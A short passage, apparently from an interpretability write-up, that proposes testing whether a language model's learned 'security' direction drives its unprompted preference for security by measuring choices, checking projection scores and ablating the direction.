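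A more direct test would combine the two kinds of evidence. The researcher would give the unsteered model many choices between security and something else, under varied prompts and roles, and record how often it chooses security. If the model consistently favours security, the researcher would check whether the projection score before each answer predicts the choice, then remove the direction. If the preference for security disappears and the other choices don't change, the representation helps produce a priority that the model shows without being told to.
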